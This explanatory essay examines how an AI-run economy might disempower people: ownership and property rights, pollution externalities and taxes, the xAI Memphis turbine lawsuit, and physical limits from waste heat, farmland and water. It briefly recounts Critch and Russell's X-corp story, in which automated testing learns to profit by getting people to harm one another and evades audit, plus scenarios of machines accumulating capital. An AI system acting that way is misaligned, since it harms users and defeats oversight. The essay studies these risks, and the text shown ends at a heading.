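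### Could people live on what they own?

Retired people don't work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Shareholders get dividends even if they have never worked for the company. If courts kept protecting property, perhaps all of humanity could live like this, owning land and companies and buying what it needs from a machine-run economy.

Retired people can have political influence without a job, but they live among people who work. In many countries, current workers' taxes pay for state pensions, and those workers accept this partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Judges and police officers have pensions too. If everybody retired, voters would still want pensions, but the people or machines running the economy would have no such personal interest in paying them.

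Shareholders are a better model, since machines could produce the profits. Millidge argues that ownership would still not be enough, and compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. The new fortunes came from factories, canals and railways instead of farmland. Landowners could in theory have sold their estates and bought shares in the new industries, but much of the growth came from small firms that reinvested their own profits and hardly needed outside investors. A saver today has a similar problem, because she can easily buy shares in hundreds of large companies but not in every startup in Silicon Valley.

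Millidge then argues that losing even a small part of their share in each round of growth would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. If newcomers capture 1% of the owners' share each round, that share halves after about 69 rounds. If they capture half, it falls below 1% after seven. He thinks established owners probably keep less than half in practice, but he offers no data for this and doesn't say how long a round lasts.

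Others expect ownership to change too little. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and therefore earn the same return. Inequality would then stay where it was when AI took over, and people who owned nothing then would have no way to catch up. This seems less likely than Millidge's picture while people are still founding companies, because founders usually keep a large part of the gains. It would become more likely once AI founded companies too.

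The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because they lost their position to other people, such as cotton manufacturers who became richer than dukes. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if machines became owners, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. Millidge does assume independent AI agents that can build up capital, but he also says that companies have little direct economic reason to create them, because AI that follows human instructions is more useful to companies. Without AI owners, the wealth that existing owners lost would go to the founders of AI companies. That would reduce most people's influence, but humans would still own the wealth.

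He also makes a point that doesn't depend on who owns what. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and mostly use their power to prevent the worst abuses. If AI managed the company, investors would know even less. They could keep their shares and votes and still have no idea when to use them, much like the boards in Critch's story.

Millidge expects most people to be much better off than today, and points out that a moderately rich person now lives more comfortably than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He also thinks that people's political power on Earth could outlast their economic power, and that the transition could take decades or even centuries. One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that disempowerment was likely but didn't think it was necessarily bad if it happened peacefully.

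People with investments can share this optimism more easily. Another comment in the same discussion put the share of US tax returns reporting rental income at 7%, and most of those people couldn't live on the rent. High returns would help anyone who could leave their savings invested. If savings grew by 15% a year, $10,000 would become about $164,000 after 20 years. But someone who had lost her job would have to spend the $10,000 on food and rent long before then.

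### Rights without leverage

Ownership is also a right, and a share certificate is worthless if no court will enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights. So the argument that people could live on what they own assumes they would keep those rights even if they were no longer needed by anyone powerful.

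People who aren't economically needed have sometimes kept their rights. Many countries protect people with severe disabilities who will never hold a job, because their families and other voters care about them. But the United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations when settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people who lived there.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but they see no natural limit to greed or competition and wouldn't trust any arrangement in which people have no power. This is a reasonable warning, but powerful people and machines would also need a motive to take what little others had. If people held 1.4% of all wealth, confiscating it would make everyone else only about 1.4% richer. That is a weak motive for overturning the law, unless people's share included much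 of the land or energy that everyone else wanted.

Powerful people also need some laws to protect themselves. A court that lets a company seize a pensioner's field may later let a rival seize the company's data centre, so even owners who don't care about the pensioner may want courts to protect her title. Those owners don't have the same reason to defend unemployment benefits or a tenant's right to stay in his flat. Property rights may therefore last longer than the rights that matter most to people without property.

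## Why would firms damage what people need to live?

A secure title protects a pensioner's field from seizure, but smoke from a smelter upwind can still destroy her harvest. The smelter's owner will have reason to release the smoke if that is cheaper than filtering it, even if he has no interest in her field. Economists explained this problem long before people worried about AI.

### What a firm leaves out

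A firm that wants profit keeps expanding as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs the firm to make. Economists call these two amounts the marginal benefit and the private marginal cost. If production also harms other people, the harm from the next unit is the marginal damage. The firm stops where

marginal benefit = private marginal cost,

but the best place to stop for everyone together is where

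marginal benefit = private marginal cost + marginal damage.

Suppose a paper mill sells each batch of paper for $100. The first batch costs $35 to make, and each further batch costs $10 more than the one before, because the mill has to run older machines and pay overtime. Each batch also puts waste into a river, which does $30 of harm to people downstream.

| Batch | Cost to the mill | Mill's profit | Profit minus harm |
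|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $65 | $35 |
| 2 | $45 | $55 | $25 |
| 3 | $55 | $45 | $15 |
| 4 | $65 | $35 | $5 |
| 5 | $75 | $25 | −$5 |
| 6 | $85 | $15 | −$15 |
| 7 | $95 | $5 | −$25 |
| 8 | $105 | −$5 | −$35 |

The mill makes seven batches. The last three earn it $45 and do $90 of harm, so society as a whole would be better off if it stopped at four. A tax of $30 a batch would make it stop there even if its owner didn't care about the river. A tax equal to the damage is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

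The best outcome in this example still includes $120 of harm from four batches. Now suppose a filter that costs $12 a batch could remove all the waste. The mill would never buy it without the tax, but with the tax it would pay $12 for the filter to avoid paying $30, make six batches, and leave the river clean. Firms that don't pay for damage may therefore neglect even very cheap ways to prevent it.

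### Industries that did more harm than they added

Some real industries cause more damage through air pollution than they add to the economy. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage from US air pollution in 2002. They used a model of how pollutants spread to calculate how much one more ton of a pollutant at one place would raise damage across the country. They repeated this for six pollutants and 10,000 sources, then multiplied the damage per ton by the tons each industry emitted. They compared the result with the industry's value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other industries.

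In seven industries, the damage was larger:

| Industry | Damage per $1 of value added | Total damage (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | $6.72 | $4.9 |
| Oil-fired power | $5.13 | $1.8 |
| Sewage treatment | $4.69 | $2.1 |
| Coal-fired power | $2.20 | $53.4 |
| Stone quarrying | $1.89 | $0.5 |
| Marinas | $1.51 | $2.2 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | $1.35 | $0.7 |

Early deaths made up about 94% of the damage from coal-fired power. These figures leave out climate change, and including it would raise coal's ratio to about 2.8. The study also leaves out water and soil pollution.

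The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study points out that the results don't mean the country should have closed these industries. If the plants had paid for their damage, they would have polluted less and charged more for electricity. Coal plants already needed permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but at most plants a ton did more damage than the permit cost. Muller and colleagues estimate that an efficient limit would have prevented about $30 billion of damage a year while raising the cost of pollution control only slightly. For sewage plants and incinerators, the ratio may look worse than it should, because the fees they charge can understate what clean streets and rivers are worth.

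The damage from all industries totaled $184 billion, less than 2% of US GDP at the time, so the study doesn't support the idea that industry as a whole destroys more than it produces. But it does show that firms can do great damage for years, even in a rich democracy whose citizens can vote and sue.

It also allows a rough check on Critch's division between a machine economy and a human economy. Utilities, transport, construction, mining and manufacturing come closest to his machine economy, and they caused about 71% of the damage. But agriculture, which he puts in the human economy, did more damage per dollar of value added than any of them, at 38 cents against 34 cents for utilities. An economy that served machines instead of people wouldn't have to be dirtier per dollar. The damage it did would depend largely on how it got its energy and how large it grew.

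### Why victims don't pay polluters to stop

If the last three batches earn the mill $45 and do $90 of harm, the people downstream could offer the mill $60 not to make them, and both sides would gain. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase used this kind of bargain to argue against the standard remedies, including Pigou's tax.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, so keeping it means forgoing that $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

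Later economists called this the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase thought that when smoke affects a vast number of people, these steps could cost more than a bargain would gain, and government regulation might then do better. But he also believed that economists generally overestimated the advantages of regulation.

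Bargaining is also harder for a large group of victims, because anyone downstream gets a cleaner river whether or not she contributes, so she may leave her neighbours to pay. It is still possible, since a water company, for example, can negotiate for all its customers. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) surveyed real cases of such bargaining and found that most of the substantial ones involved more than two parties. They couldn't tell whether these bargains reached the best possible outcome or only improved on what came before.

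A more basic difficulty is that some victims have no money to offer. If the farmer can't spare $3, he loses the crops even though they are worth more than the steer. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, explain that a person's budget limits what she can pay to stop pollution, but not what she may demand for allowing it. A woman with $500 can offer the mill at most $500 to stop poisoning her well. If she had a legal right to clean water, she could turn down $50,000. The amount of pollution would then depend on who held the right, contrary to what Coase's example suggests. Medema and Zerbe report studies of environmental goods in which people demanded 2 to 19 times as much to give up such goods as they would pay to get them.

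They also describe a problem that appears once pollution is severe. If waste has killed every fish in a river, removing one ton brings none of them back, so a fisherman will pay nothing to have that ton removed. He might pay a great deal for a cut large enough to restore the river, but a series of small bargains would never produce one. Medema and Zerbe see this mainly as a lack of information, because a fisherman who knew what the full cut would achieve would accept first steps that bring back no fish. A government that based its pollution tax on the harm done by the latest ton could make the same mistake and charge nothing for polluting a dead river.

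### When victims become poorer

To set a Pigouvian tax, a government has to put a price on the harm. It could base the price on what victims would pay to avoid the harm, but then their income affects how much protection they get.

Suppose the people downstream would give up a fixed share of their income for clean water, and automation cuts their income by two-thirds. The harm from each batch, measured by what they would pay to avoid it, falls from $30 to $10. The "efficient" number of batches rises from four to six, although each batch still makes people just as ill. If they had no income, the tax would be zero and the mill would make all seven batches. So even a government that collected a Pigouvian tax perfectly could leave people unprotected if it measured harm by their ability to pay.

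A check by Muller and colleagues shows how much such a price can matter. Their main estimate uses $6 million for the value of a statistical life, a figure economists work out from what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. When they used $2 million instead, the estimated damage from coal power fell from $2.20 to $0.78 per dollar of value added. They tested the lower figure because studies disagree about the right one, but poorer victims could have the same effect on the calculation. Coal power's estimated damage would then be less than its value added, even though just as many people died.

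A memo that Lawrence Summers signed as chief economist of the World Bank in December 1991 applied similar reasoning to poor countries. Left Business Observer published the notorious passage, which suggests that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to less developed countries. It gives three reasons:

1. The cost of pollution that harms health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so it is lowest where wages are lowest.
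2. The first pollution in a clean place probably does little harm, so thinly populated African countries are "under-polluted".
3. People want a clean environment more as they become richer and live longer.

The memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages "impeccable".

According to the people involved, Summers hadn't proposed this as Bank policy. In Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), the economist Lant Pritchett says he wrote the original seven-page memo as a critique of a draft Bank report. He doubted the draft's claim that free trade would necessarily benefit the environment in developing countries, and added an "ironic aside" about where conventional economics might lead. He says someone later took the passage out of context and put the memo's heading on it to discredit Summers and the Bank. Soon after the leak, Summers told The Harvard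 Crimson that he had written the memo himself, using irony. He also called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong". Pritchett later said he had urged Summers to name him as the author, but Summers insisted on taking responsibility for whatever he signed.

The irony works because the reasoning is recognisable. The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts* quotes a Brazilian minister who called the reasoning "perfectly logical but totally insane". EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013) gives the economist Joan Martinez-Alier's formula, "the poor sell cheap".

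By the memo's first reason, the cost of illness is lost earnings, so making someone ill costs nothing if her labour has lost its value and she has no earnings to lose. In the memo, the factory moves to where wages are low, but displacement by AI would lower wages where the factory already is.

The second reason partly works the other way. If the first tons of pollution do little harm and later tons do more, the measured damage per ton could rise in a heavily polluted world even as its victims became poorer. In the mill example, the two changes would cancel out if each ton did three times as much harm and incomes fell to a third.

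Governments don't have to measure harm by lost earnings or by each victim's income. Muller and colleagues based their $6 million on an average of 28 studies that the US Environmental Protection Agency also uses, and they didn't lower it for poorer counties. Using an average protects poor people in a country where most people are better off, but it would protect them less if nearly everyone became poor and officials updated the average. A legal right to clean air would be safer, because polluters would need consent and many people wouldn't agree to lethal pollution at any price. But someone who can't afford food may sell such a right for very little, so it would protect her better if she couldn't sell it.

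### Firms with no one downstream

If a firm makes its own workers ill, it bears some of the harm itself. Suppose $10 of the mill's cost for each batch is sick pay for workers who drink from the river. If robots replace these workers and everything else costs the same, the first batch costs the mill $25, and it makes eight batches instead of seven. The former workers still fall ill but now bear the $10 themselves, so the best number of batches is still four.

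For air pollution, though, this incentive was probably never strong. A power station employs few of the people who breathe its smoke, some of whom live 200 miles away. Muller and colleagues also note that most deaths from air pollution are among the elderly, most of whom have already stopped working, so employers lose little when they die. Rules protected these people more than employers' self-interest did, so automation would endanger them mainly if it weakened the rules. Workers who breathe dust inside mines and factories have more to lose if the incentive disappears, but automation would also end their exposure by replacing them.

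Customers give firms a similar reason for restraint. One factory's smoke kills few of its own customers, so the factory gains almost nothing by being careful. Firms as a group would lose a great deal if their customers died, so they might accept common rules. In the closed loop that Critch and Russell describe, the customers are other machines, so firms don't have even this shared reason for restraint.

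Firms can do this without knowing about the harm. A mill owner who has never looked at the river makes the same seven batches as one who has watched the fish die. Critch and Russell's category of willful indifference covers only the second owner. They illustrate it with a software company, X-corp, whose automated testing finds that it can gain users by causing people to create problems for one another that only its own products can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside organisation to audit the company. The auditors can't understand the testing system, no law requires the company to make it intelligible, and they find no fault.

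Critch and Russell think a company in this position is unlikely to reform unless outsiders might expose it or intervene. In their story, that chance arises because an employee becomes uneasy and calls an auditor. A fully automated firm would have no such employee. It might have software that detects the damage, but someone would have to want the software to report it and be able to act on the report.

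Which remedy can work also depends on whether the owner knows about the damage. A tax changes an owner's behaviour whether he is ignorant or indifferent, as long as somebody outside the firm can measure the pollution. Publishing the damage helps only if the owner didn't know about it and cares, or if other people can punish him. The study by Muller and colleagues made the harm from coal plants easier to see, but a plant that stayed within its permits could legally continue. In that case, "willful indifference" would describe the legislators who set the limits as well as the company.

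### Losing the land to a higher bidder

Even a perfect pollution tax wouldn't stop landowners from replacing crops with solar panels, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. If the panels don't harm the neighbours, the right tax on them is zero. The switch hurts food buyers but benefits landowners.

Coase describes a similar bargain in which a farmer is paid not to plant a crop. The crop costs $10 to grow and sells for $12, but a neighboring rancher's cattle would destroy $3 of it. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he would rather pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the land bare. The farmer makes more than the $2 he would earn from the crop, the rancher saves 50 cents, and the market value of production is as high as it can be. People who would have eaten the crop aren't part of the bargain. They can buy from another farm as long as there is one and they have money.

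Solar panels already bring in far more money per hectare than wheat, yet wheat farms haven't disappeared. A hectare with 0.4 megawatts of panels that produce a quarter of their maximum on average would generate 876 megawatt-hours a year. At $30 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would sell for about $26,000. A hectare that yields 3.4 tonnes of wheat at $220 a tonne brings in about $750.

One reason is that most of the $26,000 pays for the panels. If they cost $280,000, repaying that over 30 years at 5% interest takes about $18,200 a year. Maintenance and other running costs take another $6,000, which leaves about $2,000 to pay for the land. If growing the wheat costs $600, the farmer has about $150 left. The panels still leave more money for the land than wheat does, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in sales, and the builder must be able to get planning permission and a grid connection.

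Demand for electricity also limits how much cropland solar panels would take. At 876 megawatt-hours per hectare per year, panels on about 34 million hectares, or about 2% of the world's cropland, could generate roughly as much electricity as the world now uses. Long before panels covered the rest, extra electricity at midday would be nearly worthless unless someone found a new use for it. Many panels can also go on roofs or in deserts, where they wouldn't displace crops.

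If panels took enough farmland to make wheat scarce, its price would rise until some farmers could match the $2,000. With the same yield and costs, that would take a price of about $765 a tonne, roughly three and a half times the original. An adult could get enough calories from about 250 kilograms of wheat a year, which would cost $191 instead of $55. Most people in rich countries could easily pay this, and so outbid the panels' owners for the land, but someone with no income couldn't.

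AI could weaken both protections at once, by leaving people with less money for food and giving machines more uses for electricity. Higher demand for electricity could make land much more expensive. If electricity sold for $60 a megawatt-hour instead of $30 and solar panels cost the same, the amount developers could pay for land would rise from about $2,000 to $28,000 a hectare. Farmers could match that only if wheat sold for about $8,500 a tonne, and a year's grain for one adult would then cost more than $2,000. But such a high electricity price would lead developers to build on deserts and rooftops before farmland, and the extra supply would bring the price down. The price could stay high only if the machines' demand kept growing after developers had run out of such places.

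Pollution can make this competition worse. If waste from a factory ruins some farmland, less land is left to grow food, and the price of that land goes up. A Pigouvian tax could prevent that part of the harm, but people who had lost their income would still need either money to buy food or a law that kept some land for farming.

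## How much industry would make the Earth unfit for people?

A single mill can poison a river, but to make the whole planet unlivable, industry would probably have to grow enormously or release something that builds up over time. AI's part in industry is still small.

### What AI uses now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is equivalent to about 0.3% of the world's annual primary energy use, which counts all fuels as well as electricity and is about 180,000 TWh. Some of the data centres' electricity goes to email and video rather than AI, but consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total for all data centres to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

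It also expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is about 2% of what the electricity sector will emit that year, and less than 1% of the carbon dioxide the world now releases from fossil fuels.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But AI's total energy use keeps rising because more people use it, and because making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates this would add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, but it thinks known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption.

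Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. The heat from one kilowatt-hour can evaporate about 1.5 litres, so even if data centres had removed all their heat this way in 2025, they would have evaporated only about 0.7 cubic kilometres. People take roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The power stations and chip factories that supply AI also use water. One large data centre in a dry valley can still strain the local supply.

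### The gas turbines near Memphis

Local harm can be serious even when the global total is small. Elon Musk's AI company xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, without air permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

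According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP alleges that in one year the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides (a main cause of smog), 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde (which can cause cancer). The court has not confirmed these figures.

Suppose a ton of fine particles does $100,000 of harm to health and a ton of nitrogen oxides does $10,000, which are plausible round figures for a populated part of the United States. The turbines' emissions of those two pollutants would then do about $35 million of harm a year. If the turbines ran at full power all year, that would be less than one cent per kilowatt-hour, so xAI could probably pay for all of it and keep running.

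Before a large new source of pollution can get a permit, regulators decide what the best available pollution controls are, and the NAACP says xAI avoided this step by not applying. But Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and let the lawsuit go ahead. She had not yet decided whether to grant an injunction while the case continued.

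The company denies wrongdoing. It argues that losing the turbines would force its operations to "precipitously shut down", according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. The US Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, citing national security and the economy. The court refused, and on 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

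The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year could cost xAI about $45 million, or roughly 0.2% of the more than $20 billion it has invested in the Memphis area. If the court counted every turbine separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or roughly 6% of that investment.

Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis, had already fought turbines at xAI's earlier data centre, Colossus 1. Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines* says that site had 26 unpermitted turbines, which reportedly emitted more than 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides.

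The Southaven plant could supply at most about 1% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide. Its pollution could make people living nearby ill, but even thousands of such plants would not make the air unbreathable everywhere.

### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

Critch gives no quantities for the farmland, water and oxygen that run out in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Oxygen is the easiest to check. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses about 38 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, removing a tenth of the oxygen would take about 3,100 years, even if plants replaced none. People could still breathe easily, because each breath at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as a breath at 900 metres does now.

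The carbon dioxide from this burning would do harm much sooner. Fossil fuels release about 38 billion tonnes of it a year, and about half of what people emit stays in the air. At that rate, the concentration would rise from about 430 parts per million to about 8,000 in 3,100 years. Each doubling warms the Earth by roughly 3 °C, so the planet would be about 14 °C warmer than before industry. There probably isn't enough extractable fuel to release that much carbon dioxide.

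*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects estimates of how much warming life could withstand. One study suggests that 12 °C of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals, because they could no longer shed enough body heat. Another finds that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At today's rate of emissions, carbon dioxide would cause 6 °C of warming after about 280 years.

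### Heat that no filter removes

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A motor warms its surroundings, and so does a computer. Clean power can avoid carbon dioxide, but it can't avoid this heat. Balbi and Lingam calculate the resulting warming with

ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Here T is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, and ΔT is the rise in that temperature. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, 30%. The formula has a fourth root because the heat a planet radiates into space increases with the fourth power of its temperature.

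Today's energy use produces about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match that if energy use grew about 67-fold, which would take about 142 years at 3% growth a year or about 16 years at 30%.

In this formula, 2.7 watts per square metre warms the Earth by only about 0.8 °C, and warming it by 6 °C would take roughly 500 times today's energy use. Real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out effects such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. But even if each watt warmed the Earth two and a half times as much, 6 °C would arrive only about three and a half years sooner with energy use growing 30% a year.

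In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that if energy use kept rising by 2.3% a year, roughly the historical rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He doesn't expect this to happen, and uses the calculation to show that such growth has to end. He says carbon dioxide is the bigger problem today.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, estimate that growth of 2.3% would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 300 years. But they also show how much this depends on population and efficiency. For an economy of people,

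growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy.

From 1965 to 2020, those rates were about 1.5%, 1.7% and 1.2% a year, so energy use grew about 2% a year. If the population stopped growing and the other rates stayed the same, energy use would grow only 0.5% a year, and people would have 1,500 to 2,000 years. Under other plausible assumptions, waste heat never limits growth.

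This reassurance wouldn't apply to an economy of self-replicating machines, because the number of machines could keep growing after the human population stopped. If output grew by 30% a year and efficiency improved at its historical rate, energy use would still grow by nearly 29% a year. Efficiency would have to improve by about 30% a year to keep energy use constant.

### Why solar power changes the sum

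Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground beneath it would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam describe an ideal case in which a perfectly black panel turns all sunlight into power and adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power.

Real panels do worse because they turn only about 20% of the light into electricity, a figure given in *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. For each unit of electricity,

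extra heat = (share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / panel efficiency.

For a panel that reflects 10% of the light, this gives 0.5 units of extra heat per unit of electricity on farmland that reflects 20%, 1.5 units on pale sand that reflects 40%, and none on a roof as dark as the panel. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units, including the electricity, which also ends up as heat.

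Solar power therefore reduces the heat problem without always removing it. Its more immediate limit is the land it needs.

### Farmland

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, landowners cover fields with solar panels. This would take far less growth than producing a deadly amount of waste heat. A hectare of panels supplies about 0.1 megawatts on average, so panels on all 1.6 billion hectares of the world's cropland would supply about 160 terawatts. People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use grew 3% a year, it would reach that output in about 70 years. At 30% a year, it would take eight years.

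People wouldn't need all of this land to survive. At 250 kilograms of wheat per person a year and 3.4 tonnes per hectare, about 600 million hectares could supply enough calories for everyone alive today. Panels could take more than half of all cropland and still leave enough to feed everyone on plain grain. But people without money would go hungry much earlier, as food prices rose.

Industry could use other land before farmland. Panels across the whole Sahara would supply about 90 terawatts, more than four times present energy use, although cabling, dust removal and maintenance would be expensive. If energy use grew 30% a year, using the Sahara would delay the pressure on farmland by less than six years.

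Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 70 times present energy use. Waste heat would cause 6 °C of warming at 500 times present use, so an economy that ran only on panels on the ground would take all the farmland long before waste heat became deadly. Nuclear fission or fusion would need much less land but could eventually produce far more heat.

### Fresh water

People are unlikely to go without drinking water because of a shortage of energy or water. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. Desalinating enough seawater to give everyone on Earth three litres a day would take about 31 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the electricity data centres used in 2025.

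Irrigation needs much more, because farming takes about 2,800 cubic kilometres of water a year. Supplying all of that from the sea would use almost 10,000 TWh, about a third of the world's electricity. Poor farmers couldn't afford this, though a rich machine economy could.

Machines could still use up a great deal of fresh water for cooling. If industry got rid of all its heat by evaporating river water, it would evaporate the entire flow of the world's rivers, roughly 40,000 cubic kilometres a year, at about 150 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in 170 years at 3% annual growth, or in 19 years at 30%. Factories on the coast could use seawater, and much of the evaporated water would return as rain, though not necessarily where people needed it.

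The more likely danger is regional and doesn't require such growth. Farmers already pump some aquifers faster than rain refills them, so even a constant rate of pumping can empty them. Some of that water took thousands of years to collect. A town could lose its supply while the world still had plenty of water, especially if nobody with money wanted to build it a pipeline.

### Poisons

No single threshold applies to toxic pollution because poisons differ in strength and in how long they last. If the lowest kilometre of air over all land held 500 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, roughly the level of Delhi's worst winter days, it would contain about 75 million tonnes of them. Fine particles stay in the air for only about a week, so industry would have to emit almost 4 billion tonnes a year to maintain that level.

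If each plant emitted 180 tons of fine particles, as the complaint says the one in Southaven could, it would take more than 20 million plants to make the air that dirty. Nitrogen oxides from the plants can also turn into particles, but even if all of them did, it would still take more than a million plants. Older coal plants are much dirtier, so it would take fewer of them. Air this polluted would shorten billions of lives and kill many people, but judging by the most polluted cities, others would probably survive it for years.

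A small industry can do global damage if its products last long enough. Factories never made more than about a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases lasted for decades and damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Machines could be built to tolerate more ultraviolet light than people can.

In 1987, governments agreed to phase out gases that deplete the ozone layer, after scientists had found the damage. A future industry might release something worse, and perhaps nobody would detect it in time. Toxic pollution is the hardest danger to assess because we can't calculate how likely it is without knowing the substance. It also doesn't require explosive growth.

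### How much the growth rate matters

World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Oil & Gas 360 (2026). The table shows how long it would take to reach several outcomes at this and other growth rates. The fossil fuel rows assume that fossil fuels supply a constant share of energy, the cropland row assumes that solar panels supply all of it, and the waste heat rows assume that nuclear or other non-solar power supplies all of it.

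| Outcome | No growth | 1.3% a year | 3% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 6 °C | 280 years | 120 years | 76 years | 17 years |
| Fossil fuels use up a tenth of the oxygen | 3,100 years | 290 years | 154 years | 26 years |
| Energy use equals the output of panels on all cropland | Never | 160 years | 70 years | 8 years |
| Waste heat matches today's greenhouse effect | Never | 325 years | 142 years | 16 years |
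| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | Never | 480 years | 210 years | 24 years |

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so it can ruin the climate even if industry doesn't grow. Waste heat escapes into space, so if energy use stays constant, the Earth warms a little and then stops. The damage from emptying aquifers, eroding soil and releasing long-lasting poisons builds up, as carbon dioxide does. Smog is more like waste heat, since the air clears within weeks if the factories stop.

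The loss of farmland falls in between. Covering all of it within a decade would take explosive growth, but slower growth could still push people off good land one region at a time. People displaced wild mammals gradually, without self-replicating factories, by hunting and farming over many generations. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that people and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth.

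Growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary, and would probably require factories that build other factories, run by robots that don't yet exist. At that rate, energy use would double every 2.6 years, leaving people little time to notice and respond. Once solar panels covered a quarter of all cropland, they would cover the rest in about five years, so a land law that took a government six years to agree on would come too late.

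### Would clean technology or space industry help?

Cheap clean power would help most with carbon dioxide and smog. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that in 2025, for the first time, solar power was the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply. If this continues, firms may avoid a good deal of pollution because clean energy costs less, even if no one makes them pay for the damage.

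However, firms also care about speed. Some US data-centre developers are turning to on-site gas power because grid connections take too long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such power worldwide by 2030. A company might choose gas even if solar power were cheaper, as long as the turbines arrived sooner. Clean power also wouldn't stop a factory from dumping toxic waste, and solar farms would increase competition for land.

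Moving industry into space could reduce both the land it uses and the heat it releases on Earth. Abbot and Malani point out that waste heat from power generation or industry in space wouldn't warm the Earth. But to avoid that warming, the energy must be used in space too. Balbi and Lingam note that orbiting mirrors or panels that send extra energy down to Earth would warm it further.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Factories on Earth would have to build the first machines. At 30% growth, energy use would reach the output of all cropland in eight years, and space industry would have to grow from almost nothing to most of the economy in that time. Slow growth would leave more time to build it but make it much less necessary. Firms might also prefer to stay on Earth while land and minerals here remained cheaper than launches, regardless of the effect on everyone else.

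### The case for a steady state

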